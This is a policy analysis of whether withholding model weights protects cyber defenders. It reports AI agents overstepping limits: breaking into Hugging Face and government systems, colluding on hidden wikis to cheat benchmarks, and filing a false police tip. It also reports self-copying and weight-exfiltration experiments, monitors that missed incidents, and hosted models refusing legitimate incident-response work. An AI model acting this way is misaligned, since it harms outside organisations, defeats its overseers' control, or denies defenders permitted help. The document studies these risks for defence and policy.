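### What the models leave out

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured but that anyone making a real decision would need to know. They include how long different defenders take to get a usable substitute, how quickly access turns into working protection, how many attackers would act only if a model were easy to get, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Without these numbers, two people can use the formulas to find what they disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

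The formulas also treat each group's search for a substitute as independent, although a single open release can supply rogue agents, criminals and small defenders on the same day. The formulas count a substitute as either good enough or not, but a model might be able to find a flaw and still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

A published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes to attackers before everyone has installed it, so defenders who work faster can also help attackers who work from patches. Landolt and colleagues include this effect, but Commey doesn't. However, the model by Landolt and colleagues assumes a single defender who can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real security team can do.

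None of these three papers allows the number of attackers to grow by itself, as a population of self-copying agents could. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models this growth with equations from ecology. A population of agents grows if it adds new members faster than it loses them to shutdowns, expired passwords or empty accounts. Suppose 20% of the agents disappear each week, and each agent makes one attempt a week to start more, adding two when it succeeds. The population grows if more than 10% of attempts succeed and shrinks if fewer do.

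A small improvement in the available weights could therefore make no lasting difference, or it could turn a population that was dying out into one that keeps growing. Commey's formula can't represent this because it makes the gain from release proportional to q.

Agents that cooperate may also have a critical number. If a group of 50 succeeds 6% of the time and a group of 500 succeeds 12% of the time, the small group dies out and the large one grows, even though its agents are individually no more capable. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't offer it as a forecast. They conclude that developers can't judge the danger by testing only a few agents and should test progressively larger groups in controlled environments.

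Defenders can also raise the threshold. If they shut down 30% of the agents each week instead of 20%, the agents need a success rate of 15% to keep growing. A hosting company can help by finding and switching off the copies on its own servers, even if it never discovers a new software flaw.

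## Which model a rogue agent would run on

When applied to rogue agents, Commey's formulas gave opposite results depending on where an agent gets its weights. Keeping weights private has a different effect in each of three cases: the agent downloads open weights, it runs on a frontier model inside the developer's own systems or on a stolen copy of that model, or it uses a hosted model through an ordinary customer account.

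### Downloaded open weights

Palisade Research's self-copying experiment of May 2026 is the most direct public test of what an agent can do with open weights. Air and colleagues built web servers, planted one easy flaw in each, and put them on isolated networks. They told an agent to break into a named server and install a working copy of an AI model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows some of the results from more than 1,000 runs. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the first number after the hyphen is the model's size in billions of weights.

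| Model doing the copying | Model it installed | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | Itself | 19% | 7% |

The rate without refusals better indicates what a criminal could do, because anyone who deliberately releases such an agent can first remove the refusal training.

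The closed models' inability to copy their own weights matters more to the argument about withholding than the success rates do. Opus 4.6 was very good at making copies, but each copy was a Qwen model that succeeded at the same task only 19% of the time. A closed model could therefore start a population of agents, but later generations would be only as capable as the open weights available to them. In some runs, the agent found that it could download the weights from the internet instead of bringing them along.

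The results in the table don't rank the models by skill, because their tasks and set-ups differed. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, but GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large. The open models also split the job between two agents, while each closed model did everything in one session with software the researchers had written for it.

Success rates rose between model generations. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. Among the open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. An agent's chances can therefore improve a good deal even if the hardware it can get does not.

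Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. In separate tests of the larger Qwen model, second-generation agents succeeded in 9% of runs and third-generation agents in 6%. These rates again exclude refusals.

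All these rates would probably be far lower on the real internet. The servers had none of the usual defenses, such as intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable GPUs, which only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have.

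As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one in twenty of the servers an agent attacks has a suitable GPU, and that the agent succeeds on a third of those. Fewer than 2% of its attempts then produce a new copy. If defenders shut down 20% of the copies each week, as in the example based on Crawley and Tanaka's model, the population dies out when each copy makes one attempt a week but grows when each makes 13. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, so an agent with a ready supply of targets could easily try that often. Nobody has published a test of how quickly an agent can find targets.

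### The hardware a copy needs

Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, an older data-center GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. The strongest open models need much more hardware. One of them, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many as Qwen3.6-27B. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights in July 2026, recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips).

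The barrier is lower than that recommendation suggests. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI hardware, explains that the recommendation is for efficiency. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and AMD has run the model on eight of its MI355X chips. Even eight is a lot, because these are among the newest and most expensive accelerators available. In a test, Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for hardware that could run the model, or about $46,000 a month. An A100 costs roughly $700 to $1,500 a month.

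An agent that spreads by taking over machines has to use a model that fits the machines it finds, so it may be unable to run the best weights it can download. The defenders' capability lead over such an agent is the gap between their model and perhaps a 27-billion-parameter one, which is larger than the gap between the best closed and best open models. An agent that somebody funds, or that can earn or steal money, could rent better hardware, but the cloud company could then investigate the customer paying for it.

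The barrier also affects which companies' servers an agent could run on. An intruder could still steal customer data from a small hosting company with only ordinary servers, but couldn't run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B there at a useful speed. Companies with GPU servers have more reason to watch for unauthorized copies. Air and colleagues mention large file transfers and unusual GPU use as warning signs, though both are routine at companies that work with AI. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while copying the model takes an hour or less.

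A developer worried about self-copying agents should consider a model's size as well as its ability. Publishing a huge model mostly helps people and organizations that can pay to run it. Publishing a small model that is equally good at hacking would be much more useful to an agent running on other people's machines. But a model's large size offers only temporary protection, because small models keep improving and people can train them on a large model's outputs.

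### Frontier models inside their developers' systems

An agent that starts inside an AI laboratory already has a strong model and the hardware to run it. In addition to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, several others that started inside laboratories acted against outsiders in 2026.

The most unusual case involved OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) describes a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who found that agents working on a web research benchmark had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, including a German one, to help each other with the answers. OpenAI acknowledged this on September 5, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

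Later that month, OpenAI reported that its agents had also got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments, after failing to complete their assigned tasks. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) says that Australia began a forensic investigation because an agent had read nonpublic files and written files to an internal government server. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue" because OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted these agents from entering outside servers, but the lack of a restriction doesn't mean that OpenAI authorized the break-ins.

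The other main cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which developers and their partners ask a model to break into a practice system.

- Anthropic described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. Its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.
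- Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave it internet access, as Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports.
- AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

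These were mostly closed models with weaker safeguards than customers get. Anthropic had turned off the filters and monitoring it uses for released models, but the models kept their safety training. AISI had disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning how it authorizes reduced guardrails during tests. The law firm Lowenstein reviewed the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI up to early August and concluded that none of the events had happened in ordinary commercial use. The wiki case differs because OpenAI had given those agents web access as part of their task.

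Some harmful actions involved no hacking. According to Cross (2026), *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to.

Neither withholding nor publishing the weights would have prevented any of these incidents, because the agents already had the models. Proper isolation and live monitoring would have helped much more. Some of the cases also share a cause. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organizations during tests with the same company, Irregular. Similar reports from three companies are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than they first appear, though a configuration error doesn't explain why the models attacked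 real organizations once they were online.

Anthropic first said the models had believed they were in a simulation, but later withdrew much of that explanation. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitoring tools would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

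A developer has no capability lead over an agent that runs on its best model, but the developer owns the machines, can read the logs and can switch everything off. AISI used that control to stop all its runs within an hour of the alert. But METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside a leading company, which suggests that developers shouldn't count on always noticing so quickly.

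### Stolen weights

None of the agents in the cybersecurity tests is known to have taken its own weights. Anthropic says that its models didn't copy themselves out in the three incidents it first reported, and that these tests run on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

To persist outside its developer's systems, a frontier agent would have to steal its weights or find a replacement for them. The size of the weights makes theft harder. Kimi K3's take up about 1.56 terabytes and would take around three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a closed model is of similar size, its developer has some chance of noticing the transfer. The agent would then need hardware to run the model, including at least eight of the newest accelerators if its requirements are like Kimi K3's. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable agent might instead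 train or choose a smaller model, but it would then lose some capability.

Evidence is mixed on whether agents would try to copy themselves, and attempts so far have appeared mainly when researchers set up conditions to bring them out. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus, an older model, took the opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after the researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-copying by the end of 2025, although models' measured ability to do it had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

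Theft by a human is at least as plausible as theft by an AI agent, and a human would find hardware more easily. If the thief keeps the weights private, one more group has the model. If the thief publishes them, the result is the same as an open release, except that defenders have had no chance to prepare. Withholding the weights also gives people a reason to steal them, since they can't download them.

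### Hosted models used through an account

An agent that uses a hosted model doesn't need to run any weights, so the software that sends its requests can run on almost any computer, including an ordinary server at a small hosting company. The agent also gets a stronger model than it could run by itself, but it depends on an account that the developer can close.

If a developer withholds only a model's weights, a rogue agent could still run on the model through a hosting service. Withholding the weights does guarantee that somebody can cut the agent off, because usually only the developer and a few authorized cloud companies host a closed model. Publishing the weights makes even a hosted agent harder to stop, because the model can then have many hosts. If one host closes the agent's account, the agent can try another, and the original developer cannot prevent this.

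Limiting hosted use to selected parties should keep more agents out, but it doesn't always work. In April 2026, a handful of unauthorized users reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's system, and had been using it since its launch. Anthropic said it was investigating (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The users were people, but an agent with the same access could have used the model too. Anthropic could still close that access once it knew about it.

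The safeguards on hosted models should also limit what such an agent can do. Anthropic tested the filters it uses on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Separate filters for its coding tools would have blocked two of the three. Anthropic was testing its own product on incidents it already knew about, so the results probably overstate how well the filters would work against new ones.

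Selected parties often get a model with fewer of these safeguards. AISI could turn the filters off because it is a trusted tester. Of the 19 actions it recorded, 17 came from Mythos 5, which overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models it tested took no such actions in 44 runs. So the agents that overstepped had the kind of access that supporters of withholding want to reserve for careful organizations, and AISI is more careful than most. Each additional organization with this access might also run a strong model with its safeguards off. Defender-first access may still be worthwhile, but the selected organizations need to isolate and monitor their agents as well as keep outsiders away from the model.

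### Whether laboratories are the main source

Nearly all the well-documented cases started with an AI developer or one of its testers. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm can come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people misusing public models. Some readers may go further and infer that laboratories are the main source of rogue agents and that open weights therefore hardly matter.

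The public record can't support that inference, because laboratories are also where people look for incidents. After missing the fourth incident in its first search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant. It found no other case as serious. Outsiders can't run this kind of search on agents that people operate on their own hardware, because only the operators have the transcripts. The victims may not notice either. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations when it published its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

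The public record of incidents could be misleading. Suppose laboratories cause 20 incidents in a year and disclose 16 of them, while privately run open-weight agents cause 100 and investigators correctly identify 5. Laboratories would account for 76% of the 21 publicly known incidents but only 17% of the actual 120. Public trackers such as Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), which charts incidents by AI company, can't correct for this because they count only reported incidents.

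The wiki case shows that outsiders can find agents but can learn little about them. Within hours of the first report, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller used his own AI agent to find more sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, his group soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of the new sites had not been linked to any company, and much of the activity remained unconfirmed. He searched for names and phrases that the known agents used, so he was likely to find more of the same agents and miss unrelated ones.

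Developers don't disclose everything promptly either. Outside researchers, not the companies, uncovered the full extent of the wiki activity (Fortune, 2026). A survey by Salt Security, which sells security software, also suggests that AI agents commonly overstep in ordinary business use. Cross reports that nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed had confirmed or suspected an unauthorized action by an AI agent in the past year. That figure doesn't separate confirmed cases from suspected ones, or agents running on open models from those running on closed models.

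Laboratories are still a plausible source of rogue agents because they have the strongest models, run them on an enormous scale, and sometimes turn off their safeguards and order them to attack things. If another agent does something that only a frontier model can do, a laboratory or one of its partners is the first place to look. But an open-weight model could carry out less demanding break-ins, and people might not know which model was responsible.

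As of mid-October 2026, no public report had shown a population of rogue agents sustaining itself on machines it was not authorized to use. This is fairly good evidence against a large, fast-growing population, which would need so many GPUs that many owners would notice the unauthorized use. It is much weaker evidence against a few agents running unnoticed on hardware that somebody has paid for.

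## What happened when a withheld model attacked Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had withheld. According to OpenAI's technical report, only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research, and the company never intended to release it. Hugging Face therefore had to defend itself against a model it couldn't use. This makes the case an unusually direct test of both positions, though it tests some of their claims much better than others.

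### The test the agents wanted to pass

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which has 898 problems. In each one, an agent gets a known software flaw and has to write working attack code for it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI reduced their refusals and turned off the filters it applies to customers' requests. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

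The agents found ways around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13 to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026). Some agents that saw the plan declined to take part.

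*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares the investigators' accounts, which agree that the agents' goal was to pass the test but differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the solutions. METR found that they mostly joined in out of curiosity about the scoring program, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI found that most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

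Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI released that model to the public the same month. It later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incident is therefore poor evidence about ordinary hosted use, and Commey also warns against treating it as such evidence.

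### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to the ExploitGym test, and responders advise that they don't need to stop it | |
| July 5–7 | Responders shut down a service the agents had taken over, and testing resumes two days later | |
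| July 11–13 | | Agents enter production systems, and the security team cuts them off on the third day |
| July 16 | | Discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| July 19–20 | Investigates an alert on its own network and finds a link to the attack | Confirms that the evidence matches |
| July 21 | Discloses that its models were responsible | |

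OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the keys because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack at least a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, although OpenAI had the stronger models and complete records of what those agents were doing. OpenAI has since said that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the system wasn't running on these tests, so a better defensive model would have made little difference to it.

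### How Hugging Face detected and stopped the agents

Hugging Face already used language models to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with flagging the attack but doesn't name the model, so the detection supports neither side of the argument about open weights.

Detection was slower than that account suggests. Several security tools produced warnings, but nobody escalated or connected them in time, according to Hugging Face's technical report of July 27, as described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents were active over a weekend. One of Hugging Face's fixes was to make sure serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some of the delay had little to do with AI.

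The security team stopped the agents with ordinary measures. It cut off network access, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen keys. By then the agents had run code on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level control of some internal systems and downloaded private source code. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets connected with the test, and hadn't altered any public models.

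### The refusals and GLM-5.2

The team then had to work out what the agents had done. It recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and 13. The agents took roughly 4,900 of these before entering Hugging Face's production systems. On the busiest day, they averaged one action every 11 seconds. At one minute per action, one person would need about 293 hours to read them all, and a team of ten would need nearly four working days.

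Hugging Face first gave this work to hosted models. The models blocked requests that contained real attack commands because their guardrails, the company said, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face named the models only in the July report. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work". They evidently did some of it.

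The team switched to GLM-5.2, running a compressed version on its own hardware. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, decode records that the agents had scrambled, list the keys they had taken and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The estimate compares AI analysis with the usual way of working and doesn't show how GLM-5.2 compares with other models.

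Noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after decoding the agents' records. A company that revoked only the keys that the simple search found might have left an intruder with working copies of the others. The decoding was worth doing, but nobody has measured how much of the records another model, or a skilled analyst writing a short program, could have decoded.

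Some news coverage credited GLM-5.2 with more than this. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model contained the attack. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used it for the review after the security team had contained the intrusion. Hugging Face's own summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), fits the second account better. The team recovered the agents' logs while it was stopping the agents, so GLM-5.2 could hardly have analyzed those logs any earlier.

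### Whether defenders need open models

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that attackers' agents don't respect guardrails, so defenders "need the same capabilities", and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, similarly argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model had launched the attack, other closed models had failed to defend against it because of their guardrails, and an open model had helped. Ng later said in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* that his own team had had a similar experience, so the problem probably wasn't limited to Hugging Face's logs. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

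A defender can urgently need a model that won't refuse the work. But Hugging Face didn't have the same capabilities as its attacker. It used GLM-5.2, which was weaker than the best closed models but useful because it didn't refuse and could run on the company's own machines. GLM-5.2 had been public since June. The case therefore supports keeping existing open-weight models available, but it is weak evidence that developers should publish their strongest ones.

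Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have been left with the American ones that refused. This is a fair warning about bans, although the company might still have found a suitable American open-weight model.

The case for prior approval starts with the safeguards, which caused the refusals and which a developer can relax for a particular customer without publishing any weights. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, announcing on July 21 that it had added the company to its trusted access program (OpenAI, 2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the program as giving Hugging Face frontier models without the restrictive filters. If Hugging Face had had that access by July 11, it might have done the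 whole analysis with a hosted model.

Approval came eight days after the team had cut the agents off. Anthropic now aims to decide in two days, but a company that applied when the agents entered on Saturday would still have waited until Monday, the day Hugging Face stopped them. Approval can substitute for an open model only if defenders get it before they need it and the approved version accepts attack records.

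Privacy would also have been harder to protect. Hugging Face valued that none of the stolen keys left its systems during the analysis. The keys became less sensitive as the team revoked them, but the logs still described the company's internal network. If the team had used an OpenAI model, it would also have been sending evidence about the attack to the company whose agents had carried it out, a risk nobody could have known about at the time.

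David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. Lifting those limits would have helped Hugging Face, but it would also help anyone who wanted to use a hosted American model to attack a company. OpenAI had reduced refusals for the agents that broke in, so the incident is a weak argument for reducing them for everyone.

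Hugging Face gave more modest advice than its chief executive did. It told defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A company can follow that advice and also apply for trusted access. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has published a comparison of GLM-5.2 and an approved hosted model analyzing the same records, so it isn't clear how much better one would have been.

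Smaller companies may find the advice hard to follow. A reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether Qwen3.6-27B, which needs far less hardware than GLM-5.2, would have been good enough. The published accounts don't answer that question, which may be the most useful one for a small hosting company. Delangue seems to recognize that open weights aren't enough by themselves. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that his requests to OpenAI after the attack included $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defenses.

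### A stronger attacker that lost its access

The attacker ran on a stronger model than the defenders had, with its refusals reduced, and hundreds of copies shared what they learned. Hugging Face still removed it, because the company owned the machines and could disconnect them. This is evidence that a defender can succeed without the better model.

However, the agents had already reached the test solutions when the team cut them off. A stronger model might have helped Hugging Face more before the attack, by finding the flaws first, though the company might not have needed the strongest one. Its report, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says the individual weaknesses were familiar ones that a capable human attacker could have found, including overly broad access and keys that stayed valid for too long. The number of attempts was new,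 and although most failed, together they produced a route through.

The agents' goal probably limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the report, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a cloud service a command that could have destroyed something, it asked for a simulation, a precaution that a criminal's agent would have no reason to take.

These agents also didn't have to secure their own survival. They tried to keep their access to Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI was supplying the model and the hardware. An agent trying to persist would have had to copy its weights and find GPUs, and it might have acted very differently inside a company full of AI models and GPUs, so Hugging Face's success is only weak evidence of how well defenders would do against such an agent.

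Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but could not shut them down. After July 13, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on July 19. OpenAI then began stopping the tests, and by July 25 it had halted all use of the research model. It could do this because it held the only known copies of the weights. That control is the best support this case gives for withholding, although OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to use it.

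Two members of Congress introduced a bill on July 23 that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. The bill cites the incident as an example. A developer couldn't shut down a model whose weights it had already published.

Publishing the research model wouldn't have prevented the attack, since the agents already had it. It also wouldn't have given Hugging Face much time to prepare. OpenAI began the training runs that produced the model in May and June, so even immediate publication would have left only a few weeks to use it to search for flaws. Keeping the model private stopped other people from running similar agents on it, but this protection may not last, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

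## How long the lead lasts and whether restrictions can preserve it

OpenAI could shut down the model that attacked Hugging Face because nobody else held its weights. Once somebody publishes weights that are about as good, a developer loses that power and defenders with access to its model lose their capability lead. In tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the length of the lead depends on decisions in Beijing as well as in Washington.

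### How testers measured the gap

For its July 2026 estimate, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short hacking exercises. Eighteen are suited to a technical person with little security experience, 25 to someone with one to three years in the field, 19 to someone with three to ten years, and eight to someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. AISI then found closed models with similar success rates and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

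AISI also tested the models in simulated networks. In one, an agent that already has network access attempts a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models even when it was new. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

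AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks, and because a model can fail either by getting stuck on a hard step or by losing track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders or security tools. In similar internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

These tests gave every model the same amount of text to work with rather than the same amount of money, so they understate what a cheap model can do on a fixed budget. The open models were much cheaper than Opus in the network runs. On exercises that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an agent running on its own or stolen hardware would have different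 costs.

The US government's testers reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines each model's results from several tests into one score, statistically adjusting for each task's difficulty. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking, which put it about four months behind, and close to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) across all subjects, which put it about six months behind.

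The gap behind those averages varies widely between tasks. GLM-5.2 almost equaled Mythos Preview on a high school mathematics competition, scoring 98.6% to Mythos Preview's 99.5%. It scored only 42% to Mythos Preview's 80% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. The gap was almost as wide on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a full attack. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than CAISI did.

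### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published between those dates, reported ExploitBench scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, which gives some idea of how much scores can vary between evaluations.

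Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any part of the attack. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed. The license may restrain companies that Moonshot could sue, but it won't stop a rogue agent from using the weights.

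Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had evaluated, about four months behind the best American models. The article also reports the results of Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes further tests, which the security firm Irregular published in October.

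| Open-weight model and test | Its result | Closed models' result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, progress toward full attacks on the 41 browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| GLM-5.2, 285 difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3, full takeovers using the 41 browser flaws | 0 | 20 (average of the strongest models) |
| Kimi K3, average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 (average of the strongest models) |
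| GLM-5.3, complete attacks on the browser flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
| GLM-5.3, full control in a separate set of 100 tasks | 4% of trials | 6% of trials (Mythos Preview) |
| GLM-5.3, multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10, in a different set (GPT-6 Astra) |

GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on the browser flaws, where the difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be luck. The gap looks wider on the separate tasks, where GLM-5.3 took full control only two-thirds as often, but both models succeeded too rarely for the ratio to be reliable. Mythos Preview, however, was the best model of April. GPT-6 Astra, the best of October, did far better than GLM-5.3 in Irregular's results, although the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

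Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two models share a base model, so all the improvement came from post-training, the training that developers do after the first and usually most expensive stage. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2, so defenders can't count on a long, visible training run to warn them that open models are about to improve.

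### What a lag in months leaves out

An open model's lag is how long ago closed models reached its level. It doesn't measure how much closed models have improved since. CAISI put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both four months behind, but closed models can improve a lot in four months, as they did with Mythos Preview in April, or hardly at all. Defenders care about the size of the capability gap during an intrusion, and the lag in months is a poor guide to it.

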